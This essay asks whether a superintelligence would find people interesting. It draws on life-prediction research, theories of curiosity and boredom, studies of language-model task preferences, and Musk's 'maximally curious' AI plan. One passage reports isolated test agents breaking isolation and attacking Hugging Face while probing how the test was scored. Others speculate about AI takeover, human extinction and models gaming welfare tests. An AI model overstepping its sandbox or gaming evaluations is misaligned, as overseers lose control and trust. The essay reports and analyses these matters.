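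The best model using government records scored 0.59, and the best using the survey scored 0.76. The two groups of people differed somewhat, but the records gave no advantage when both models predicted the same people. One team used the approach of life2vec, a Danish model that treats a life as a sequence of events. *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* (2024) had claimed that life2vec beat earlier methods "by a wide margin" on outcomes such as early death. In the Dutch contest, this approach and a language model trained on descriptions of people's lives both scored 0.57, slightly below ordinary decision trees.

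A model given only people's answers about whether and when they wanted a child scored 0.64. People evidently know things about their own futures that decades of official records do not contain, and asking them can give a machine some of that information.

*LifeSentence* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest recent result. The researchers trained a language model on the lives of about 65,000 Germans, written out as events such as finishing school, marrying and falling ill. Given a life up to a random point, the model predicted the next type of event correctly 61.6 per cent of the time, compared with 58.2 per cent for the best older method. It predicted both the event and the person's age correctly in 35.3 per cent of cases, compared with 15.0 per cent for the older method. This is real progress, mostly in timing. But the task is easier than the Fragile Families Challenge, because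 the next event may follow almost automatically from the last one, as the end of military service follows its start.

Whether a culture's course can be predicted is harder to test, since we have only one copy of each culture. In 2006 Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts addressed this by creating several small cultures. They let about 14,000 people listen to 48 unknown songs and download the ones they liked. They put some participants into eight separate groups, where each person could see how often others in the group had downloaded each song. One song finished first in one group and fortieth in another. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but knowing the songs and the listeners' general tastes was not enough to predict which song would win.

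### What would a greater mind still get wrong?

Larger models should close some of these gaps. Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026) tested 85 small language models in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* and found that those trained with more computing power made steadily smaller errors in predicting survey answers, laboratory choices and people's later lives. From tests of 35 other models, they expect quick gains on most survey and laboratory tasks but slower gains in predicting later lives. Bigger models were no better at reproducing some human biases, such as dislike of risk. None of the models was large by current standards, so the trend is only a weak guide to a superintelligence.

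In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace wrote that nothing would be uncertain to an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and could analyse all this information. *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (2024) quotes the passage and argues against drawing a fixed line between errors we can reduce and errors we can't, since new data and methods keep reducing errors that once looked permanent. However, after interviewing 40 families from a long-running study, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues concluded in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023) that many lives would remain hard to predict even with complex algorithms and a great deal of data.

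One reason is that small causes can have large effects. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, a tiny error in measuring the present keeps doubling. A forecast then stays useful for roughly:

doubling time × log₂(largest tolerable error ÷ error at the start)

If errors double every day and the largest tolerable error is about a thousand times the starting one, the forecast lasts ten days. Measuring everything a thousand times more precisely adds only ten more days. A superintelligence could build better instruments, but each further ten days would require another thousandfold improvement, and quantum physics, as usually interpreted, limits how precise the measurements can get.

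Many small accidents have no lasting effect. A girl who misses her bus gets to school late, and by the next day it usually makes no difference. But a moment's delay can change which sperm reaches an egg, and so which child is born. Sivak and colleagues simulated the role of chance in conception, miscarriage and failed contraception, and estimated that chance would limit even an otherwise perfect model to an F1 score of about 0.86 to 0.94 on their survey group. They accept that better biology might predict some of what they counted as chance, but that would require data on individual cells that nobody is likely to have.

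A learner would find no pattern in the delay, which is noise, but it could find patterns it had not foreseen in the child's behavior if she had a new idea or started a new fashion. Most of what she did would still resemble what billions of other people had done.

People can also upset a prediction by reacting to it. A man who hears that he will order tea may order coffee out of spite. But Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed in 1954 that some public predictions can still come true. Suppose a candidate's supporters grow complacent when the polls look good, so that her share of the vote is 90 per cent minus half the share the pollster announces. If the pollster announces 70 per cent, she gets 55. If he announces 60 per cent, she gets exactly 60. An accurate forecast like this exists whenever the result changes smoothly with the announcement. There may be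 none for the man ordering a drink, because he has only two choices and can always pick the one that wasn't predicted.

A predictor can avoid the problem by keeping its forecast to itself, unless its actions reveal it. The spiteful customer would also be dull once the predictor knew that he always does the opposite of what is forecast. Someone could toss a coin to try to defeat every prediction, but then her choices would be pure noise. People would stay interesting for longer if they studied the predictions and invented new ways of behaving in response, as traders do when a profitable pattern becomes widely known and stops working. This seems the most likely of the three sources of unpredictability to keep producing new patterns, provided people can see what the machine predicts and can think of something it hasn't already considered.

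Finally, some processes may have outcomes that nobody can learn without running them step by step. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls this computational irreducibility. His favourite example, Rule 30, starts with a row of white cells and one black one, and sets the colour of each cell in the next row from the three cells above it. The rule fits on one line, but the pattern soon looks random, and in 2019 Wolfram offered a prize for settling whether there is any shortcut to the colours of its middle column. If human history is like this, even a superintelligence could not learn how it turns out without working through every step.

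A machine might still predict what we will do before we do it. If it could simulate everyone on Earth a million times faster than real time, it would get through a century in 53 minutes. However, it would have to start with a perfect copy of the present. Otherwise small errors would grow, and it would simulate a possible century rather than ours.

Such a process can be interesting or dull whether or not it has a shortcut. A learner that knows Rule 30 can describe the whole pattern in a few symbols, so the millionth row, though unknown to it, gives it nothing more to compress. Other simple rules, such as that of the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, produce shapes that travel, collide and build other shapes. An observer can find regularities in how these shapes behave and use them to skip some of the steps. Human history has many such regularities in how prices, languages and institutions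 change, and a learner could keep finding them without ever being able to predict the whole.

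## Would a superintelligence feel boredom or curiosity at all?

Schmidhuber's learner loses interest in things because its designer rewards it for finding new patterns. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* that a superintelligence might have no such reward and still study the world thoroughly, dropping a subject once it had learned enough. They accept that any capable mind has to learn about the world in order to steer it. In animals, a feeling of curiosity helps with this. People also enjoy and value the feeling, and may even warm to a raccoon that seems curious about a sealed container. But a mind could instead decide what to investigate by estimating how useful each piece of information would be.

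### Two levers

The value of information is how much learning something before a decision improves the decision's expected result. Suppose a machine has 100 pulls to divide between two levers. The first lever gives a reward of 0.6 every time. The second gives either 0.9 every time or 0.1 every time, and the machine assigns each possibility a probability of one half.

If the machine knew which kind of lever the second one was, it would earn 90 half the time and 60 the other half, or 75 on average. Without that knowledge its best choice is the first lever, because the second pays only 0.5 on average, and so it would earn 60. The information is therefore worth 15. To get it, the machine has to pull the second lever once. That costs nothing if the lever turns out to be good and 0.5 if it turns out to be bad, or 0.25 on average. So a machine that tries the second lever first can expect:

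½ × 90 + ½ × (0.1 + 99 × 0.6) = 74.75

With fewer pulls left, it has less opportunity to use what it learns:

| Pulls left | Known lever only | Unknown lever first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 6 | 7.25 |
| 100 | 60 | 74.75 |

One trial reveals everything there is to learn about the levers, and the machine then pulls the better one 99 times. The same calculation produces every pull, though an observer might attribute the first to curiosity and the rest to a lack of imagination. Computer scientists call this the trade-off between exploration (learning about the options) and exploitation (using the best option so far).

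The calculation can also justify retrying a lever the machine has rejected. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the bad lever has since become a good one and will stay good. Checking loses 0.5 if nothing has changed, and gains 0.3 on each remaining pull if it has. With 1,000 pulls left, the expected gain is about 3 and the expected loss about 0.5, so the machine should check. With 100 pulls left, the expected gain is only 0.3, so it shouldn't. A superintelligence that had learned all it needed to know about people might likewise check on them again in case they had changed.

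Real curiosity often brings benefits that nobody could have calculated. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of someone who digs up an odd-looking patch of soil for no particular reason and finds treasure. They argue that a mind could handle such cases by noticing how often odd things have proved valuable and adopting a policy for investigating them. It might investigate every strange squawk from the bathroom, but dig up discoloured soil only when digging took little effort. They also doubt that human curiosity is well tuned. For a long time people were satisfied that Thor caused lightning, while students today are often bored by the much more useful mathematics that explains it.

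They don't expect a mind without curiosity to want curiosity, either. They compare offering it to offering a driver a pill that would make her love opening car doors. She needs to open the door to go shopping, but the pill wouldn't make her a better shopper, and she might never leave the driveway.

The argument is weaker for a mind that starts out curious. Yudkowsky and Soares think that such an AI might well replace its curiosity with a more efficient calculation. Yet they say that a machine that wanted only titanium cubes would refuse to become one that wanted happiness, because it could foresee making fewer cubes as a result. By the same reasoning, a machine that wanted knowledge for its own sake would refuse to become one that wanted knowledge only when it was useful. It might improve its methods, but it would have no reason to give up the aim. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that language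 models may end up valuing some useful strategies for their own sake, as people did. Whether a superintelligence would be curious therefore depends largely on what it wants by the end of its training.

### Cheesecake until the end of time

Yudkowsky and Soares treat boredom the same way. They imagine a superintelligence that controls a billion galaxies and wants only to eat cheesecake, the tastier the better. It can't work out the best recipe in advance, so it spends a million years and one galaxy trying every plausible kind, never the same one twice. Once further improvements become negligible, it turns the other galaxies into the best cheesecake it has found and eats that until the end of time.

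They don't expect a real AI to want anything so simple. But the example shows that a mind can search thoroughly and then repeat itself forever without making a mistake by its own standards. Such a mind would know that a person would find its life dull, and wouldn't care. *Won't it realize that its goals are boring?* says that even an AI that did experience boredom wouldn't be bored by the same things as a human.

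Yudkowsky had made a related argument in 2009, in *In Praise of Boredom*. He ranked boredom with sympathy and consciousness as one of three human qualities whose loss would remove most of the future's value. In his view, boredom evolved because it made our ancestors explore, but people now want novelty for its own sake. He also noted that this desire is selective. Nobody wants to get bored with breathing, but people do tire of playing the same level of Super Mario Brothers over and over, even if a few pixels change colour.

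Two species with different kinds of boredom might therefore misjudge each other. Yudkowsky suggests that aliens who got bored more easily than we do might look at one day in one person's life and ignore the rest of us. Aliens whose boredom resembled ours might find us worth visiting, and neither reaction would depend on which species was more intelligent.

One reader replied that Yudkowsky was describing his own tastes, since plenty of people are happy to keep winning the same way for years. Another mentioned bowling and the racing game Mario Kart. This is a reasonable objection to his account of people, and it also counts against the idea that every intelligent mind needs novelty, because if humans differ this much, machines could differ more.

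Yudkowsky also worries slightly that a mind that fully understood its own thinking would find everything dull. A conscious chess program might enjoy each game as new until it could watch its own code and see the same steps run every time. He doesn't predict this, and a mind that could edit itself could keep its own workings from boring it. Another reader offered a simpler answer, that the problems are the interesting part rather than the procedure for solving them.

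### What boredom is for

Andreas Elpidorou, a philosopher at the University of Louisville, argues in Scientific American's *What Happens if an AI Gets Bored?* that advanced machines will probably experience something like boredom. He defines boredom by its function, as a state that signals that an agent's situation is less engaging than it expected and pushes it to do something else. If this definition is right, a machine with such a state is bored, whatever it is made of. Elpidorou thinks machines that direct their own learning will need this state, because without it they might learn the same fact repeatedly or sit idle. Bored people have set forests on fire and, in one case, stolen a tank, so he worries that a confined superintelligence would have to be entertained.

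The machine with the levers is a counterexample to the claim about need. It never gets stuck, yet it doesn't expect to be engaged and has no alarm that goes off when it isn't. One could still call it bored when it leaves a lever, but a feeling can lead to different choices than a calculation. In 2014 the psychologist Timothy Wilson and colleagues left people alone for 15 minutes with nothing to do except press a button that gave them an electric shock. Twelve of 18 men and six of 24 women pressed it, although all of them had said they would pay to avoid the shock. A machine that switched activities only when it expected a better result wouldn't have pressed the button. The forest fires are therefore a warning about machines whose boredom works like ours.

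A better argument for building in such drives is that working out what to study can take too much computation. The calculation is easy with two levers, but a mind deciding what to study would have to consider everything it might observe, what it would do next in each case, and what it might observe after that. With ten possible actions and ten possible results at each step, there are 100 ways the first step could go and 10²⁰ ways the first ten could. Schmidhuber's case for building in curiosity rests on this limit. A learner that can't do the full calculation needs a simpler substitute, such as the reward for unfamiliar pictures that helped a program through *Montezuma's Revenge*.

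Human boredom may be a substitute of this kind. In 2013 Robert Kurzban and colleagues proposed that mental effort feels unpleasant, and dull work tedious, because the brain is estimating what else it could be doing. The person experiences this estimate as a feeling, without being aware of the calculation behind it.

A superintelligence would also have limited computing power, so it would need shortcuts. But it could use a shortcut without valuing it for its own sake. A doctor can order a routine blood test without feeling curious about the patient, because she knows from experience that routine tests sometimes find something. Evolution made us value some of our ancestors' useful habits for their own sake, and training could do the same to a machine. This seems most likely in a system that learns from human writing, because people often write about what fascinates and bores them.

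### What language models choose

A language model first learns to predict human text. Its developers then train it to answer as a helpful assistant, a character researchers call its persona. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) tested which tasks 20 such models from ten companies choose to do. Each model had to carry out the task it picked, so its choice had consequences. The paper defines a preference as a stable tendency to choose one thing over another, whether or not the model feels anything.

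In one experiment, models chose between two versions of the same job, one twice as long as the other. Half the jobs were tedious: converting temperatures, writing Roman numerals and putting words in alphabetical order. The others were creative: writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke meanings for acronyms. Each model made 900 choices. Wang and colleagues found that, among jobs that needed the same amount of text, most models chose the short version more often for tedious jobs than for creative ones.

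This gap was wider in more capable models. Its correlation with a general index of ability was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering and 0.58 among the nine that answered without reasoning first, though the latter could be due to chance. *Social Priors* (2026), a later study that reuses the forced choice, describes tedium as the largest known preference in this field.

Wang and colleagues find this surprising, because companies sell these models to do tedious work and often train them on it. They had no access to the models from before assistant training, so they couldn't tell whether the tendency came from human writing. The models may be avoiding likely mistakes rather than repetition. The tedious jobs have right and wrong answers, and a longer list offers more chances to make a mistake, whereas a metaphor can't be marked wrong. A test with long, repetitive tasks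 that have no wrong answers would help separate the two explanations.

In a second experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. Of the 200 questions, 180 came from users of the website Quora. Wang and colleagues wrote the other 20, based on what models write when they can write anything they like. Almost every model preferred these 20 to all the Quora questions. The most and least popular types of question were usually more than 600 points apart on the Elo scale used to rate chess players, which means a model would choose the most popular type over the least popular about 97 per cent of the time. But because the 20 questions were designed to match the models' free writing, this mainly shows that the models are consistent.

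The models' choices among the human questions are better evidence of how they respond to people. They preferred explaining concepts and solving technical problems to recommending products, making ethical judgements or giving relationship advice. They also favoured questions with a distressed tone and avoided those where an honest answer would be unwelcome. These choices may reflect a taste for ideas over everyday affairs, except when the person seems distressed.

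When Wang and colleagues gave the models free time, the models wrote similar essays. Another AI model labelled 336 of 400 essays "contemplative", and the most common themes were memory and attention. The models differed more when they could use a computer and search the web. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw the Mandelbrot set and run Conway's Game of Life, while GPT 5.4 read astronomy news. Schmidhuber would expect a curious machine to like the Mandelbrot set and the Game of Life, because both produce endless patterns from simple rules. Both are also favourites of human programmers, whose writing the models learned from.

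A model's preference is more convincing if the model gives something up for it. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) describes a test in which models read letters and could earn or spend coins depending on what they chose. One model sometimes passed up the option that would have made it more productive. The researchers acknowledge, however, that the difference in price was so large that some models may have based their choices only on coins.

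### Four generations of Claude

Anthropic has tested its Claude models for preferences since Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. That model avoided harmful tasks and preferred being free to choose what to do. *Task Preferences*, a guide to a later assessment, reports that across 3,600 tasks Claude Mythos Preview favoured difficult work more strongly than any earlier model tested. It was also the first with a clear preference for tasks that called for independent exploration.

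Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, describes two tests. In one, researchers wrote sets of tasks that differed in a single respect, such as difficulty, and measured how often the model chose each over a fixed group of other tasks. In the other, the model chose between pairs of tasks, drawn from 3,640 realistic ones, over 50 rounds. Like its predecessors, Opus 5 chose beneficial tasks and avoided harmful ones. It also favoured tasks that let it create something and decide how it should turn out.

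Its most distinctive preference was for puzzles with tight constraints. It rated some tasks much higher than earlier models did, including an original puzzle whose answer is the puzzle itself and a history of physics in which Newton never wrote the *Principia*. Three of its twenty favourite tasks concerned AI introspection or alignment. Only one was an urgent "rescue" of someone with a practical problem, a kind of task several earlier models had favoured.

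All three models liked moderately hard tasks best, but they differed on the extremes. Mythos 5 preferred the hardest tasks to the easiest, Opus 4.8 preferred the easiest to the hardest, and Opus 5 showed no clear preference between the two. They differed even though the same company made them, so one model's preference is not a reliable guide to the next model's.

Opus 5 also produced text that resembled frustration, an emotion related to boredom. During training, it found two defensible answers to a probability problem and switched between them 30 times, writing "ARGH" and "WHY IS THIS SO HARD", before settling on one. A person would probably have given up or picked one at random much sooner. In Elpidorou's terms, the text showed the alarm but little sign of the push that is supposed to follow. Outbursts this strong were rare, peaking at about 0.2 per cent of the training transcripts.

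### When models talk to each other

In 2025 Anthropic also let two copies of Claude Opus 4 talk to each other with no task. In nearly every conversation they soon turned to consciousness and their own existence. The word "consciousness" appeared in all 200 of the 30-turn conversations, about 96 times each on average. Many ended in mutual thanks, talk of cosmic unity, Sanskrit phrases or near silence. The welfare section of the Opus 5 system card lists no such test, so it is hard to say whether the tendency has lasted.

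These conversations seem to be only weak evidence for Schmidhuber's prediction that AIs will be more interested in one another than in us. The copies had no news, no work and nobody else to talk about. Each also tended to agree with the other and add a little, so a slight leaning could grow over 30 turns until nothing else remained. The vocabulary came from human spiritual writing. The copies were evidently not looking for new patterns either, since they could end up exchanging empty lines.

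Agents behave differently in larger groups. Moltbook, a forum meant only for AI agents, opened in January 2026. David Holtz of Columbia University studied its first three and a half days, when about 6,000 agents posted or commented. More than nine in ten comments received no reply, and about a third of all messages were exact copies of a few templates. Agents wrote a great deal about their own identity, and the phrase "my human" appeared in about one in ten distinct messages. People had set up these agents and could tell them what to post, so the forum is poor evidence of what agents would discuss on their own.

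AI agents given a task talk mostly about the task. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files during a cybersecurity test, and many of them attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The research institute METR investigated and concluded that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to understand how the test was scored. Agents can pursue such a question very persistently because their success in training depended on answers of that kind, which explains the behavior without anything more like curiosity.

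Researchers have also tested whether models favour AI over people. In 2025 Walter Laurito and colleagues had several language models choose between pairs of products, scientific papers and films, with one item in each pair described by a human and the other by a language model. The models tended to choose the item the AI had described. They chose products described by GPT-4 about nine times in ten, while human judges chose them about a third of the time. For papers and films, the judges also tended to prefer the AI's text, though less strongly than the models did, so better writing may explain part of the models' preference there.

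A model may prefer AI-written descriptions only because familiar phrasing persuades it more. This preference could harm people who have to sell things to machines, but it is weak evidence about whether machines find people dull. Under Schmidhuber's theory, a learner should actually be less interested in text that resembles its own, because it can already predict it.

Some models also favour their own kind in how they treat each other, which is separate from how interesting they find each other. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) observed five models in seven situations, including one where a subordinate agent expressed distress. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed more concern for models from their own family than for other models. The study compared AI recipients only with one another, so it doesn't show that either model would favour an AI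 over a person.

### How much a persona can tell us

A persona is partly a performance. An actor can play a bored clerk without being bored, or a naturalist without caring about birds. When a model writes that it finds a puzzle delightful, it may be producing what a likeable assistant would write. Making the model carry out its choice, as Wang and colleagues did, rules out empty talk, but the model may still be choosing in character.

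Models can also tell when someone is testing them. Wang and colleagues think this matters less in their experiments, because there is no obvious "right" choice between sorting 40 words and sorting 80. It matters more in interviews about a model's feelings. When Anthropic interviewed Opus 5 about its circumstances, 96.9 per cent of its responses included a warning that its self-reports were unreliable. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz suspects, in *Claude Opus 5*, that the model's good welfare results mainly show that it is the best test taker so far.

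Further training can change these traits quickly. Opus 4.8 came out six weeks after the previous version, and Mowshowitz's *Opus 4.8 Part 2* describes it as more focused on its tasks than earlier Claudes, "at the expense of whimsy and curiosity". His *Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5* reports that early in Opus 5.5's training, 40 per cent of its responses gave some support to having a lasting memory, but by the end almost none supported it for its own sake. In September Anthropic wrote that Opus 5.5's results probably mix character, tone, awareness of being tested and welfare, which it can't yet separate.

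Before Opus 5's assistant training, Anthropic asked the model the same questions about its situation and found its answers much more varied and sometimes incoherent. This earlier version often took the interview at face value, while later versions leaned towards neutrality or distrust and explained at length why they should. So Claude's steady character owes a lot to assistant training, and different training at that stage could have produced a different character.

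None of this makes the preferences unreal. People also get their tastes from their genes and upbringing, and a woman's love of chess is real even if her father taught her the game. The results are evidence against the idea that an AI will have only the aims its builders chose, since no company set out to make a model that avoids alphabetical lists. They also give some support to the view that human interests will carry over to AIs from human writing.

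These findings are much harder to extend to a superintelligence. Wang and colleagues compared existing assistants that companies had trained in similar ways, and found that the more capable models had stronger and more consistent preferences. If that trend continued, a superintelligence might have very definite tastes, but it might also be trained differently. It might learn mostly by trial and error, with human writing as only a small part of its training, and it might be able to change its own drives. If it valued finding things out for their own sake, it would have a reason to protect that interest while it changed everything else, but if it had only learned to act curious to please people, it could stop once it no longer needed to please them.

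## Would people be safer if it found them interesting, or if it found them dull?

Musk hopes that a curious AI will keep people because they are interesting. Schmidhuber expects advanced AIs to lose interest in people, and thinks this will keep us safe. Both assume that how an AI treats people depends largely on how much attention it pays them.

### Musk's curious machine

When Musk launched the AI company xAI in July 2023, he said he wanted its AI to be "maximally curious". The blogger Scott Alexander quotes his explanation in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

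1. A maximally curious AI tries to keep the world interesting.
2. A world with people in it is more interesting than a world without them.
3. A maximally curious AI will therefore preserve humanity.

Musk supported the claim about people by remarking that Earth is "vastly more interesting than Mars". He preferred curiosity to moral rules because anyone who writes such rules has to decide whose morality to use. He also feared that an AI with a clear idea of good might flip and pursue the opposite. This is called the Waluigi effect, after Luigi's evil double in the *Super Mario* games. Alexander sees little evidence for it, since OpenAI trained ChatGPT hard against Nazism and he has never seen it start praising Hitler. He adds that if the effect were real, curiosity would be no safer, because a flipped AI might prefer moon dust to cities and sterilise Earth.

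Musk repeated the argument in an interview with the writer Walter Isaacson for *The Builders*, a podcast released on 20 October 2026. According to 快科技's *马斯克发出惊人预言* (2026), a Chinese report of the interview, he said that an AI curious about the universe and life might prefer to see humanity develop and settle other planets. He also doubted that it would want to rule us, since people don't usually interfere with chimpanzees in the forest.

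A loose Chinese translation, 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), puts the chimpanzees in a nature reserve, where people mark out a boundary and leave the animals to themselves. In an ordinary forest, chimpanzees are safe only until someone wants the timber. A reserve protects them better because people have agreed to keep loggers and farmers out.

Musk doesn't treat the argument as a guarantee. In July he told The Economist that it is hard to imagine the chimpanzee in charge, and Népszava's *Elon Musk* notes that he did not withdraw his earlier estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI wipes out humanity. He told Isaacson that people would probably not stay in control of far greater digital minds, and added, "I hope the AI is nice to us", according to Semana's *Elon Musk propone cambiar las historias sobre inteligencia artificial* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk says ‘people will find ways to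 be happy’* treated that remark as a joke. But an AI could be curious without being nice, or the reverse.

He also told Isaacson that if we live in a simulation, whoever runs it will end boring simulations early, so the most important thing is "just don't be boring" (IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Brands Sam Altman 'So Deceptive'*). This would put humanity in the position of Scheherazade, who tells the king a new story every night so that he will put off her execution. The stories only delay it, and in the usual ending he spares her after a thousand and one nights because he has come to love her.

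By December Musk was giving other reasons. In an interview with *Tablet* magazine, he suggested that people could serve as a safeguard if digital minds turned out to be less reliable than ours, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Fears Losing Kids and His Mind Most* (2026). That would make people useful, but not necessarily interesting. He also wanted to "imbue AI" with American values such as freedom of thought (Freedom Bunker's *Elon Musk Makes Unsettling Prediction About The Future Of God* (2026)). In a Chinese version of the conversation, 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), he proposes that an AI might aim to maximise freedom of action for humanity as a whole. Here Musk is choosing whose morality to use, which he had hoped to avoid in 2023.

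凤凰网's *马斯克称超级智能将远超人类，人类或沦为“黑猩猩部落”* (2026) reports that in the same interview, Musk suggested aliens may not have visited us because they find us too primitive. He compared them to people who sail past an island of chimpanzees, take one look and leave because there is nothing to discuss. If a more advanced mind could react to us like that, Musk can't rely on a superintelligence to stay interested.

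### Fruit flies and control groups

Alexander replies to Musk that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and the flies usually fare badly. An AI might find human suffering more interesting than human happiness. If it found both interesting, it could let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group.

Human researchers have done milder things of this kind. In New York in the 1960s, an adoption agency placed several sets of identical twins and one set of triplets in separate homes. A team led by the psychiatrist Peter Neubauer was interested enough in the children to visit them for years to see how their upbringing affected them, but didn't tell the families that the siblings existed.

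An AI's interest in people can also run out. Alexander recalls that scientists have occasionally set up colonies of happy, well-adjusted rats to see what would happen. Once they knew, they went back to measuring how long a rat struggles before it drowns. An AI that had watched people flourish for a thousand years might want to try intelligent lizards instead.

It might not need living people for most of its questions, either. Alexander suggests that it could dissect a few thousand people, work out the general principles and then run simulations. Simple simulations might be enough, like the citizens in the computer game *SimCity*, who have little more than preferences about traffic. It might also be curious about the wrong parts of us. If it found fingerprints hard to predict but could easily predict human cooking from how taste works, it might grow trillions of fingers in vats and feed everyone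 sludge.

Any of these guesses about what an AI would find interesting could be wrong, but they illustrate the gap in Musk's argument. Many possible worlds are interesting, but people live well in only a few of them, and curiosity alone gives the AI no reason to choose one of those few.

The AI might even prefer a world with nothing in it that we would call interesting. By some formal definitions, random noise is the most complex thing there is. An AI that used such a definition would rank people above moon rocks, as Musk wants, but below noise. Schmidhuber's compression progress gives noise no value, but Yudkowsky's encryption device would score higher than people on that measure.

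Alexander also objects that nobody knows how to make an AI maximally curious. Developers reward behaviour that looks curious, and many different aims could produce it. Suppose an AI uncovers lost Mayan cities and sends probes to Neptune's moons. It might want to know about people and planets, as its developers hope. But it might instead want complete knowledge of every atom in the solar system, and an empty solar system would satisfy that aim because it would contain nothing for the AI to be wrong about. Or it might be curious only about things that already exist, and forbid people to have children because they would complicate what it was studying. All three aims could produce the same behaviour in training, and the differences might appear only once the AI had enough power to pursue its aim fully.

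Alexander would rather have an AI that follows orders. Musk could tell it to be curious, and tell it to stop if it began dissecting people, whereas an AI whose only aim was curiosity would have no reason to listen. An obedient AI is dangerous too, because somebody has to give the orders. Alexander appreciates that Musk doesn't want to be a dictator, but he points out that by choosing the AI's goal, Musk is already giving it an order he can't take back.

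### What else could it do with the same atoms?

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a superintelligence would be curious at all. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, they argue that even a superintelligence fascinated by people could find far more interesting uses for the matter and energy that people take up.

Musk compares a world with humans to one without them, but an AI deciding what to do with Earth would compare humanity with everything else it could put there. A man who enjoys his piano may still sell it if he would enjoy a billiard table more and doesn't have room for both. Similarly, a superintelligence that liked studying minds could design new ones to study. Yudkowsky and Soares think that for almost any set of values, the most fascinating mind possible would not be human.

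They support "almost any" by pointing to the wide range of things a mind could value. That range doesn't tell us which values training would produce, and an AI that learned what counts as interesting from human writing might share our bias towards people. But human taste is only partly reassuring. People liked wolves enough to take them in, then bred some of their descendants into pugs. An AI fascinated by people might likewise change us to suit it better. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that the outcome would probably be horrible if something like a human were the most fascinating thing an AI could imagine.

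An AI might also value people as part of its own history, though they think this very unlikely. It could do so without keeping anyone alive, by preserving human brains in something like amber or keeping a file that records how our atoms used to be arranged. Oxford's natural history museum treasures the head and foot of a dodo, though the species is extinct.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe the most plausible story they know in which people live on, though they don't call it a happy ending. The AI keeps records of humanity while its probes spread through space, and one day the probes meet distant aliens who want to buy a copy of the records. The aliens run digital humans for purposes of their own, and the humans in this alien zoo can argue about whether everyone on Earth really died.

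### Can the argument be repaired?

Musk's argument would be stronger if he claimed that living, free people are a source of information the AI can't replace, and that keeping them takes very few resources. The argument would then no longer depend on people being the most interesting thing available.

An AI that wants to know what humanity will actually do can't replace people with a simulation. Small errors in the simulation's starting point would grow, so it might reveal general laws of how societies work, but not how this particular society would turn out.

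The people also have to be free, because captivity changes behaviour. In 1947 Rudolf Schenkel described fierce contests for rank among wolves in Basel zoo. The zoo had shut adult wolves in together, whereas most wild packs are two parents and their young. The biologist David Mech helped popularise the idea of the "alpha wolf" in a 1970 book, then spent years correcting it. A superintelligence that kept people captive would also risk mistaking their behaviour for normal human behaviour.

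Earth catches only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. If an AI collected all the rest and left us our share, each year it would give up the energy the Sun emits in about a seventieth of a second.

Whether this answers Yudkowsky and Soares depends on how the AI's interests add up. Suppose every extra watt it spends on research is worth as much to it as the one before. Then it should spend Earth's share of sunlight on whatever yields the most per watt, and people would have to beat every alternative. But suppose instead that its returns diminish, so that it gains one unit of knowledge each time it doubles the energy it spends on other subjects. If it gives up a small share s of that energy for our sake, it loses:

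log₂(1 ÷ (1 − s)) ≈ 1.44 × s

With s at 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, the loss is about 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ units. The AI would then learn more by leaving people their sunlight than by taking it, if they taught it even a billionth of what it would learn from doubling all its other research.

This repair would work only if the AI valued facts about our particular history more than general laws. It would also have to want variety, so that no amount of knowledge about physics could make up for losing the only human race. It would have to prefer watching undisturbed people to experimenting on them, although experiments are usually a better way to find causes. These tastes would have to last as long as we hoped to survive. A devoted historian has roughly this combination of tastes, so it is not absurd, but telling an AI to be "maximally curious" wouldn't produce it.

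Even an AI like that would be protecting its source of information rather than the people in it. It would find wars and plagues informative, and stopping one would spoil the data. It also might not want eight billion people. The precision of an average grows only with the square root of the sample size, so with eight million people its estimates would be about 32 times less precise, but still very precise. A smaller humanity would invent less, though, so the AI might keep more of us.

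Wildlife film-makers normally follow a rule of not interfering. While filming emperor penguins for the BBC series *Dynasties*, shown in 2018, a crew found a group trapped with their chicks in an icy gully. The crew broke the rule and dug a ramp, which let many of the penguins climb out. Interest had brought the crew to Antarctica, but it gave them no reason to intervene.

Human interest has both helped and harmed chimpanzees. In 2008 Sophie Köndgen and colleagues reported that human respiratory viruses had killed chimpanzees that researchers had accustomed to people in the Taï forest of Ivory Coast. But the researchers' presence had also kept poachers away. In American laboratories, scientists infected chimpanzees with hepatitis because they are so much like us. People's interest in an animal may protect it or harm it, depending on what they want to find out.

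### Left alone, like ants

If a more powerful mind's interest is dangerous, people might prefer to bore it. Schmidhuber told The Guardian in 2017 that our best protection would be the AIs' lack of interest in us, and that they would give us about as much attention as we give ants. He argues that minds attend mainly to their equals, and that most species' worst enemies are their own members. Ants have done well without our attention. Patrick Schultheiss and colleagues estimated in 2022 that about 20 quadrillion are alive at any one time, or roughly 2.5 million per person.

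A mind that found people dull would have no reason to dissect them, raise them in control groups or grow their fingers in vats. So if Schmidhuber's hope came true, people would avoid the worst outcomes that Alexander describes, and no one would have to give an AI the right sort of curiosity.

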